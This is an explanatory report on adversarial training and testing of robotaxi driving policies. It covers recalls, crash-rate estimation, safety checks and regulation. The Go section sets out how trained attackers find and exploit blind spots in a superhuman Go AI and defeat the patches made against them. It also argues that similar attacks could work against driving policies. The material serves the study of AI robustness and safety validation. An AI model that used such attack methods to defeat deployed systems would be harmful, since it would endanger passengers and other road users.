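The large robotaxi companies have moved towards generative simulation. Waymo (2026) announced its World Model in February, when its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. In one example, the simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images as the car evades a wrong-way vehicle. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) explains that the model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates virtual environments from text descriptions, and that Waymo wants to train its software on unusual scenarios in these environments. A spokeswoman quoted by Transport Topics said the company can now explore situations its fleet never observed.

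This goes beyond *World Engine*, which can rebuild and vary only failures that begin with a recording. But generating a wrong-way driver on request is different from searching for the situation where the policy drives worst. In these statements, Waymo does not say whether an adversary selects the scenarios, how much the training reduces crashes, or whether anyone outside the company has evaluated the simulator.

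Baidu announced Apollo World in November 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that simulated cars and pedestrians react to the robotaxi, and that its software receives generated camera and lidar data for entire trips. HK01's *百度披露Apollo World世界模型 無人車虛擬世界路測1天抵現實3年* adds that the system can generate situations that have not yet occurred on real roads. Reactive road users are an improvement on log replay, but they are adversaries only if they are rewarded for making the robotaxi fail.

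Accounts differ on what Baidu uses Apollo World for. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that it is already training Baidu's robotaxis, but Lucia mentions only testing and validation. Baidu's chief architect for driving called it an examiner, which fits testing better. The difference matters because a simulator used only for testing can reveal a weakness but does not correct it.

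Baidu says Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day. Each new version of its driving software needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average, which the simulator could cover in about a week. Simulated kilometres could replace road tests only if they match reality closely enough, and none of the reports on Apollo World includes a measurement of how closely they do. The reports also don't mention adversarial training or an independent evaluation.

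Baidu's criteria for a good world model include the right test, which is whether skills learned in the simulator still work in the physical world. IT之家's *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相* reports that Baidu counts this as part of physical accuracy. The other criteria include keeping objects stable over long runs and responding without delay.

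## Hazards and attackers missing from training

Even in a simulator that matched real roads perfectly, adversarial training would reveal only the failures that the adversary can cause. The adversary searches only the variables that engineers let it change. In CAT and ADV-0, these are the 240 numbers that describe the path of one car. Changing them cannot put water on the road, close a lane or alter what the ego vehicle does after a crash.

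### What the adversary cannot vary

Write $x$ for the variables that the adversary controls and $c$ for everything else, such as the condition of the road. Training keeps $c$ at some value $c_0$, so that

$$\min_{x} J(\pi_\theta,x,c_0)\ \ge\ \min_{x,\,c} J(\pi_\theta,x,c).$$

The left side is the lowest return that the adversary can cause, and the right side is the lowest return when the rest of the world can change too. A cleverer adversary or a longer search gets closer to the left side but doesn't narrow the gap between the two sides.

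Giving the adversary control of a new hazard helps only if the simulator models what the hazard does to the car and the reward counts the result as bad. Suppose the adversary can flood a lane, but the simulated car drives through water as if the road were dry. If the reward is one point per metre of progress, a policy that drives 100 metres through the flood earns 100 points, and one that stops after 36 metres earns 36. Training would then teach the policy to drive into floods.

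### Four failures on real roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

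An adversary would have needed to control the water's depth and current, not just add visible water, because the car noticed the water and still chose the wrong response. The simulator would also have needed to model a vehicle floating or losing its grip, which a kinematic bicycle model cannot represent. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour stops in about 36 metres, so it can stop in time if the policy recognises the danger from further away than that.

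Waymo's next recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

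Here the adversary would have needed to place signs and cones and decide which lanes were closed. To test the car's priorities, it would also have needed to create another hazard at the same time. An adversary that can only move cars could create that second hazard but not the closure. The reward matters too, because one that penalises only collisions and leaving the road does not penalise driving through an empty construction zone.

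On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi (Just Auto, *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*). The robotaxi could not stop in time. It then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while following its programmed instruction to pull over (TFLcar, *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*). Cruise told NHTSA that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

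An ordinary adversary's search leaves out collisions between two other road users, the position of an injured person, and what happens after the ego vehicle's own collision. ADV-0 estimates the return only up to the first crash, so it would give the same score to a car that stays still afterwards and one that drives off. A simulator that registers collisions from outlines seen from above also cannot represent a person underneath the car.

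More driving would not have made up for this. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that without a software update, its cars could have put someone in this danger again about once every 10 to 100 million miles. Apple's self-play policy drove about a billion miles in training, enough for 10 to 100 such collisions at Cruise's rate, but only if the simulator could produce them.

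On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path (quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its label for her several times and that the safety driver was watching a video. According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

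An adversary would have needed to move a pedestrian across the road away from any crossing, a modest extension of moving a car. It would also have needed some control over her appearance, such as the bicycle or the lighting, or over the labels themselves. In a simulator without sensors, such as Waymax, an adversary could send a pedestrian into the road, but the simulator would always give the policy the correct label for her.

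These cases illustrate the limit of the adversary's search, but none of them shows how the companies trained their vehicles. The Chinese outlet 具身研习社 (2026) assumes in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* that floods and construction zones appear in training before a car reaches the road, and suggests that familiar scenes can still combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs to produce new failures. Cruise's instruction to pull over and Uber's handling of jaywalkers also look like programmers' choices, which training a policy might not have changed. Recalls record only the hazards that got through, so they can't be used to determine how many hazards training misses.

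### Trained attackers in the game of Go

These hazards arose by accident, but an attacker can also study a finished policy and search for ways to defeat it. The most thorough experiments on this come from the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. The researchers trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

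Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to KataGo to counter the attacker's trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. So they trained a second attacker, which learned a different trick. KataGo is already superhuman with 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3 per cent of its games to the second attacker without the patch and 95.7 per cent with it. With ten million steps per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

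The second attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudges, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from such positions. This nearly eliminated the known attacker's wins, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the hardened program at 4,096 steps.

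Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained an attacker and the Go program in alternation for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often each defended program lost to attackers trained against it.

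| Defence | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

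Different attackers produced these results, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences. The defences still made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But that attacker had used less than 5 per cent of the computing spent on the program it beat.

The nine rounds are the closest parallel to the driving methods. With a little look-ahead, each hardened program could usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them, but the programs generalised poorly to new attacks. The final attacker used the same kind of ring with a different arrangement of stones inside it, a change that would not make defending harder for a human.

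KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Rings can differ in size, the stones they enclose, their connections and much else, so the number of possible situations is enormous. These situations rarely arise when the program plays itself, which leaves many flaws uncorrected. An attacker exploits one or two of these flaws and gains little by finding more, so training against it repairs only those.

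Later research has reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining KataGo's type of network with transformer layers lowered the attack probability from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. The test used 24 recorded games from the original attack, and recorded games cannot adapt to a new defence as a trained attacker can.

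Tseng and colleagues had also suggested policy-space response oracles, a method that trains players against a growing population of strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this method in another two-player game. The method made the trained players harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still succeeded in 97 per cent of games from one side and 88 per cent from the other.

### How far the Go results apply to driving

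Most road users do not want to crash, and a driver who rams a robotaxi risks injury and prosecution, while a Go player risks nothing by trying a strange move. The Go attackers also practised against a copy of the program, and robotaxi companies have good reason to keep their software private. Unlike a Go program, a car can often stop and lose only time when it meets something its software cannot interpret, although Waymo's car did not stop for the flood.

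KataGo's history suggests that people rarely find such flaws by chance. Go players, some of them professionals, had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary driving may likewise rarely trigger similar flaws in a driving policy, but road testing may miss them for the same reason.

It should be easier to build a robust program for Go than for most other tasks. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, that Go programs already play far better than people, and that nothing in the game forces a trade-off between ordinary strength and resistance to attack. A driving policy, by contrast, has to handle continuous movements, weather and millions of camera pixels. Adversarial training can also make it overcautious in ordinary traffic, and its failures can kill people.

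Keeping the software secret gives limited protection, because an attack developed against one program can work on others. The attacker trained against KataGo also beat two other superhuman Go programs, in 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games, without any training against them. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Any weakness would also be common to a whole fleet. In both of its 2026 recalls, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, so an attack that worked on one car could well work on thousands.

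The traffic prior in adversarial training adds to this problem, because an attacker can choose the movements that the prior makes rare. The policy would have little practice against them, just as KataGo had little practice with rings.

The Go results are therefore a strong reason to expect that someone with a copy of an adversarially trained driving policy could train an attack that works against it in simulation. It is less certain that people could carry out the attack with real cars, because they would have to reproduce its timing on the road. The Go results are also a poor guide to crash rates in ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone tries to cause a crash.

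### Widening the search

Giving the adversary more variables, such as standing water, lane closures, lighting, pedestrians and falsified sensor readings, would cover more hazards and attacks, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with five settings each make about 9.8 million combinations for a single road scene. At the 3.34 seconds CAT takes per scene, trying them all would take just over a year.

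A learning adversary does not have to try everything, but it may settle on the first weakness it finds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative, MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to look for damaging examples across many kinds of situation instead of a single worst one. MADRID needs no trained attacker and does not depend on how the policy works inside, so it could in principle search road conditions as well as movements. Engineers would still have to retrain the policy on what it found.

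Training against many attackers at once has a similar purpose. According to *DiffFP* (2025), such methods often need more computing, remain sensitive to how engineers tune the adversaries, and bring smaller gains as the population grows. ARC's results fit this pattern, since its policies did worse with 50 adversaries than with 25. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attackers took 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to produce attacks with less computing, so that a program can train against many more of them.

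None of this helps with a variable that no one has thought of. Before the Cruise crash, engineers could have let an adversary place an injured person under the car, but only if they had imagined that situation and built a simulator that kept running after the impact. Engineers also need a way to measure how plausible each new variable's values are. A traffic model trained on recordings from dry roads can't be used to estimate how often a lane floods, and without that information an adversary could flood every road.

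### Hazards suggested by language models

Language models can propose hazards that are missing from driving recordings, because people have written about floods, roadworks and fallen pedestrians. An engineer could ask for a hundred ways a road can become impassable and get many that no list of variables included. Generative world models can then turn the descriptions into camera images.

However, an image of deep water does not make the simulated car float, so training may still reward driving through it. The reward also has to reflect the right response. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and a language model that had learned this from ordinary road-safety advice might have approved of what the Cruise car did. Language models also tend to propose dangers that people have already described. People had not described the rings in Go as a danger before the first attacks, so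 a list drawn from earlier writing about Go would probably have left them out.

### Learning from failures on the road

Fleet failures reveal hazards that nobody thought to model. 具身研习社 argues that companies should use each failure for training and testing. They could rebuild a construction-zone incident with different speeds, cone positions and neighbouring cars, then check that the retrained policy had not become overcautious elsewhere. *World Engine* does roughly this, but varies the traffic, not the cones. The outlet also warns that similar incidents may need different repairs, because missing a sign is a perception failure, while seeing the closure but prioritising another hazard is a planning failure.

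This approach works only after something has gone wrong. At Cruise's estimated rate, Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles would have included between 2 and 20 collisions like the one in San Francisco, each putting people at risk of serious injury before the fleet could learn from it. Repairing one failure also doesn't necessarily prevent its variants. Waymo's cars drove between cones in the Bay Area a month after other Waymo cars had passed closure signs in Phoenix, and the hardened Go programs lost to new arrangements of a trick they had trained against.

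Deliberate attacks are even harder to prepare for, because a fleet has no examples until the first attacker succeeds. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. For a fleet, this might mean noticing a series of odd near misses around the same vehicle. The fleet would not see these near misses if the attacker practised in a private simulator.

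Companies can also keep their cars away from hazards their policy handles badly. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This protects passengers without waiting for a better policy, but it depends on someone predicting where the water will be, and a car could still meet a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

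## What adversarial results prove about safety

Policies trained with ADV-0 still crashed in 28.9 per cent of scenes when its adversary attacked them. This figure does not measure how often they would crash on real roads, where other drivers do not attack in every nine-second scene. The adversary makes dangerous situations more frequent, which raises the crash rate even if the policy drives exactly as before. Testers have to correct for this increase to estimate how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic.

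### Converting test crashes into road crashes

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 kilometres of ordinary traffic, but an adversary produces one every 100 kilometres. In 10,000 kilometres of testing, the policy meets 100 of these cut-ins and crashes in 30. The raw crash rate is 3,000 per million kilometres. But the adversary made the cut-in 1,000 times as common, so each crash should count as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted total is 0.03 crashes in 10,000 kilometres, or 3 per million. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since a million ordinary kilometres contain ten such cut-ins and the policy crashes in 30 per cent of them.

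This correction is called *importance weighting*. Write $x$ for everything the other road users do in one test, $P(x)$ for the probability of $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in the test. After $n$ tests, the estimated crash rate per test is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/q$ is the weight, which is 0.001 for the cut-in.

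Observing 30 of these crashes in ordinary traffic would take about 10 million kilometres, so the adversary makes the test 1,000 times shorter. With 30 crashes in 100 cut-ins, chance variation means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2.2 and 4.0 per million kilometres. The estimate also covers only crashes caused by this cut-in. Crashes in the kilometres between cut-ins are no more common in the test than on the road, and 10,000 kilometres would probably contain none.

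The attack results for CAT and ADV-0 do not include importance weights. CAT always selects the candidate path with the highest score, so the sampling probability $q$ is zero for all the others, and no weighting can recover ordinary traffic from its attacks. These results can show which policy better resists a given attack, but nobody can convert them into crashes per kilometre.

### Wrong frequencies and missing dangers

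The weights are only as accurate as the assumed natural frequencies. If the cut-in actually occurs once in 20,000 kilometres, the policy will crash 15 times per million kilometres on the road, five times the estimate, and the test will not reveal the error.

The frequency of rare events is also the hardest to measure. If a million kilometres of recordings contain ten dangerous cut-ins, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true frequency is about 5 to 18 per million kilometres. This uncertainty alone widens the estimated crash rate to between 1.4 and 5.5 per million kilometres. If such a cut-in occurs on average once in 100,000 kilometres, a thousand hours of recordings at an average of 25 kilometres per hour have only a 22 per cent chance of including at least one.

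Errors can also multiply within a scenario, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a traffic model overestimates the probability of each of 80 successive movements by 10 per cent, it overestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about 2,000.

Weighting cannot account for dangers that the tester never tries. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) states that a correct estimate requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every $x$ that can occur in ordinary traffic and lead to a crash. Suppose that pedestrians on dark roads cause another 5 crashes per million kilometres, but the tester can move only cars. The true rate is then 8, but the estimate stays at 3, and more testing only narrows its margin of error.

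Testing a danger too rarely is almost as bad. Suppose broken-down lorries block the lane once in 10,000 ordinary kilometres, but an adversary that mostly generates cut-ins produces one only once in a million. Each crash into a lorry then has a weight of 100. A test of 10,000 kilometres has a 99 per cent chance of including no lorry, and the estimate will then be too low. If the policy does meet one and hits it, that crash adds 10,000 crashes per million kilometres to the estimate. The formula is correct on average over many tests, but the result of any single test is misleading.

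A company with a fleet on the road can check some of its assumed frequencies by counting dangerous cut-ins and near misses, without waiting for crashes. But it can count only the dangers it has defined, so the estimate still omits hazards that nobody modelled.

### An adversary trained to measure

Feng and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, trained an adversary to help them measure a crash rate precisely, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. Their background traffic behaves as it does in recordings of human driving, except at selected moments, when a neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle carries out an adversarial manoeuvre. The vehicle's ordinary manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, which helps keep them from becoming too rare in the test.

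The network's reward in each test is

$$r(x)=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\;\frac{P(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\;\frac{P(x)}{q_b(x)},$$

where $q_\pi$ describes the traffic that the network would currently produce and $q_b$ the fixed traffic used to collect its training data. A test without a crash earns zero. A crash earns a penalty, which is largest for crashes that the current network would produce too rarely compared with ordinary traffic. The network reduces the average penalty by making the crashes that matter most on the road more common in the test. Feng and colleagues derived this reward from the variance of the crash estimate, so a higher reward means that fewer tests are needed.

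Ordinary reinforcement learning could not learn from so few informative moments. In a simpler experiment, where the only goal was to cause crashes, it made no progress. Dense reinforcement learning, which trains only on the critical moments, removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps from training in that experiment, and the network learned to cause crashes.

The table shows how many tests each approach needs to estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent.

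| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

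The two-lane motorway provides the best check of the method, because the researchers also ran 234 million tests there in ordinary simulated traffic. The policy crashed about 20,000 times as often with the adversary, in 0.32 per cent of tests rather than 0.000016 per cent. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the rates for different types of crash. The adversary reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,000, because the crashes had unequal weights. The adversarial test needed roughly 290 crashes to reach the required precision, whereas about 30 would be enough in ordinary traffic.

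In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on real roads at two closed sites in Michigan. A simulator supplied all the other traffic, and the car's computer received the positions of these virtual cars as if they were there. The claimed speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from these tests. The figures for ordinary traffic must be calculated, since nobody could drive 25 million tests on a track. With only 156 tests, a rare type of crash with a large weight could easily be missing, and the calculated margin of error would then be too small.

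Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the crash rate in ordinary *simulated* traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes from recordings of human driving, which is a much bigger assumption than any in the weighting. Their tests vary the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, temporary roadworks or many other conditions that affect a car. Within those limits, the study is strong evidence that an adversary can speed up the measurement of a crash rate without distorting it.

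### How many kilometres without a failure

Driving on public roads avoids the need for a traffic model, because real traffic contains dangers at their natural frequency. But it takes an enormous distance. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This probability falls to 5 per cent when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ kilometres without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

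$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The policy retrained with *World Engine* drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a safety intervention. This result is compatible with a policy that needs an intervention every 67 kilometres on average.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

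Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even a perfect record over that distance would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. It takes fewer miles to measure the rates of more common events. The same paper cites an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than the general driving population. This is good evidence about the complete service, including its sensors, maps and restrictions on where it drives, but it cannot show how much any training method contributed.

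The $3/n$ rule also requires that the policy and the roads stay the same. If a company replaces the policy after 100 million miles, those miles are evidence only about the old policy. Miles on dry, familiar streets likewise provide little evidence about driving in snow.

### Why the examiner must be separate

Adversarial training favours policies that withstand the training adversary, so success against that adversary is weak evidence of general safety. CAT's advantage over log replay was much smaller against SAGE's attacks than against its own, and the hardened Go programs remained vulnerable to newly trained attackers.

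In principle, importance weighting could give a correct crash rate even with the training adversary, if the adversary gave every dangerous event enough probability and the test used newly generated scenarios. Training adversaries seldom give every dangerous event enough probability, because they concentrate on the few attacks that currently work best. The adversary that Feng and colleagues built for measurement was less specialised. They trained it with one driving model and then used it unchanged on another, where testing with it was still about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

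A fixed set of test scenes loses its value if engineers keep using it to improve the policy. Suppose a policy fails in 40 of 500 scenes and the team retrains it until it passes them all. The team cannot then use the $3/n$ rule to put the failure rate below 0.6 per cent, because it chose the policy for passing these particular scenes. To get that bound, it would have to test the policy on a fresh random sample of scenes.

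A better test freezes the policy, trains new adversaries against it by a different method, and uses recordings kept out of training. If it runs in the same simulator as the training, it still has that simulator's errors, such as tyres that grip too well. Tests in another simulator or on a track can expose these errors. The people running the test should also gain nothing from a good result, because they choose which scenarios to include, how often to assume they occur in real traffic, and which attacks to permit, and these choices can greatly change the reported crash rate.

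Passing any number of tests does not guarantee that a policy will succeed in an untested situation. If 3,000 random scenarios produce no failure, the failure probability is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for scenarios drawn in the same way. The policy could still fail every time in some situation within that 0.1 per cent, and an attacker could create that situation deliberately. A policy that handles cut-ins at 10 and 12 metres may still fail at 11, because ordinary training does not limit how sharply a neural network's output changes between similar situations. Testing every path another car could take is impossible. Even if each of the 240 numbers describing the path had only two possible values, there would be about $10^{72}$ paths.

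### Proofs and run-time checks

*Formal verification* replaces samples with a mathematical proof that covers every case in a model. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car in front both travel at speed $v$. The ego vehicle reacts after a time $t$ and brakes at $b_{\text{ego}}$, while the car in front brakes at no more than $b_{\text{lead}}$, which is the larger of the two. The ego vehicle cannot hit it if the gap is greater than

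$$d_{\min}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{ego}}}-\frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}.$$

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear driver reacts in half a second, and the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at no more than 8, the required gap is 18.3 metres. The formula covers every braking pattern by the front car within these limits, so there is no need to search for a worse one. But if the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, which good tyres on a dry road may allow, the required gap rises to 23.3 metres, and 18.3 metres no longer guarantees that the rear car can stop in time. The guarantee also fails when another car cuts into the gap.

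Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules, uses such distances. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that such rule-based models handle interactions among only one to three road users. A proof about a following distance also does not cover a learned policy that fails to keep that distance. Engineers would have to either verify the neural network itself for every permitted input or enforce the rule while the car drives. Feng and colleagues consider formal methods critical for trustworthy AI but say that several major challenges remain. They suggest combining formal methods with testing, for example by calculating which positions vehicles could reach to find the critical moments to test.

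A *run-time safety check* monitors the policy on the road and overrides it when its plan looks dangerous. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs on roadside computers and coordinates several automated vehicles. Each vehicle sends its planned path and a processed view of its surroundings. The roadside computer predicts the next three seconds of traffic and checks for collisions, ignored stop signals, stalled vehicles and deadlocks in which cars wait for one another. Vehicles with safe plans continue, and the others receive a replacement path, with hard braking as a fallback.

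On a benchmark with seven driving systems, COSAFE reduced safety violations by 87.80 per cent on average. It works without retraining the policy, so it could catch failures that adversarial training missed. It aims to keep traffic safe from one step to the next, which depends on accurate perception and prediction, and on vehicles following their assigned paths closely. Its check also has a three-second limit, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres. With a half-second delay, the car can stop in about 43 metres on a dry road, but it needs 77 if a wet road halves its braking, so the check might detect a stationary obstacle too late.

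### What regulators require of simulated evidence

In June 2026, members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems. One set, UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, an almost identical global technical regulation, is for countries outside that agreement, including the United States, Canada and China. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to an AFP report on CTV News. UN News (2026) put the date about a month after adoption, but the secretary is probably the better authority.

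According to UN News, the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The outcome does not depend on any single crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting, explains that the regulations rely more on safety management, a *safety case* and monitoring after approval than on fixed pass-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

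An adversarial crash rate could form part of that argument, but the manufacturer would have to show that the simulator was credible for the purpose. In June, a proposed amendment to the global technical regulation, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), called for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the programs that generate the test. This would matter a great deal for adversarial results, because a simulator without realistic tyres might be adequate for gentle lane changes but unsuitable for the violent swerves that attacks provoke.

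The rules also provide for some outside testing. The European Commission explained in April that assessors choose scenarios for confirmatory tests, taking into account the system's design and the claims in its safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may run these tests virtually if the tests stay within the toolchain's capabilities. Confirmatory tests are a useful safeguard against manufacturers testing their systems only on familiar scenes, but they are less demanding than training a new adversary against the finished policy.

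Much of the detail is still unsettled. A draft guidance document covers how to judge the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations, and the working party was still considering a revised version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the rules set no fixed level of realism but require quality in proportion to the risk and an explanation of any mismatch with real tests. rFpro sells driving simulators, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The European Union's own approval regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains.

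A low crash rate under attack does not count as proof of safety under either of two related voluntary standards. ISO 34502, published in 2022, gives developers guidance on finding critical scenarios and evaluating automated vehicles in them, but applies only to motorways and similar limited-access roads. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it.

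### A competent human as the benchmark

Checking whether a car matches a competent human requires an estimate of what that human would have done in the same situation. Waymo (2026) uses the *Reference Driver*, the model it developed with Delft University of Technology, as a benchmark for how a careful and competent driver avoids collisions. The model could also help label avoidable crashes for training.

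*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. The model tracks another car by the size of its image and how fast that image grows, so it misses small differences in speed at long distances. It simulates several paths the other car might take, favouring those that obey traffic rules until the car breaks one. As the model's current plan looks worse, a measure of surprise builds up. When this measure reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash against keeping its lane, its speed and a smooth ride.

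These steps reproduce human delays. In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly while both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second. The model took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to change its plan. Moving a foot to the brake pedal took 0.2 more, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people react when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car enters their lane. They then tested it, without further changes, on a situation in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model can reproduce human behaviour beyond the data used to adjust it.

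The Reference Driver also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car steered straight at the driver at a shallow angle, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3 per cent of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6 per cent. In the harder version of the junction test, a variant that replanned immediately, without first accumulating surprise, avoided every crash. A driving policy could therefore match the Reference Driver and still crash in situations where a faster machine could avoid a crash. The benchmark suits the legal comparison with a competent human, but training should aim to avoid more crashes than the Reference Driver does.

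Scanlon and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, the company's earlier model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, in 16 simulated conflicts. The software prevented collisions in 12 and NIEON in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the software had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every simulated event, which is more persuasive than the collision count.

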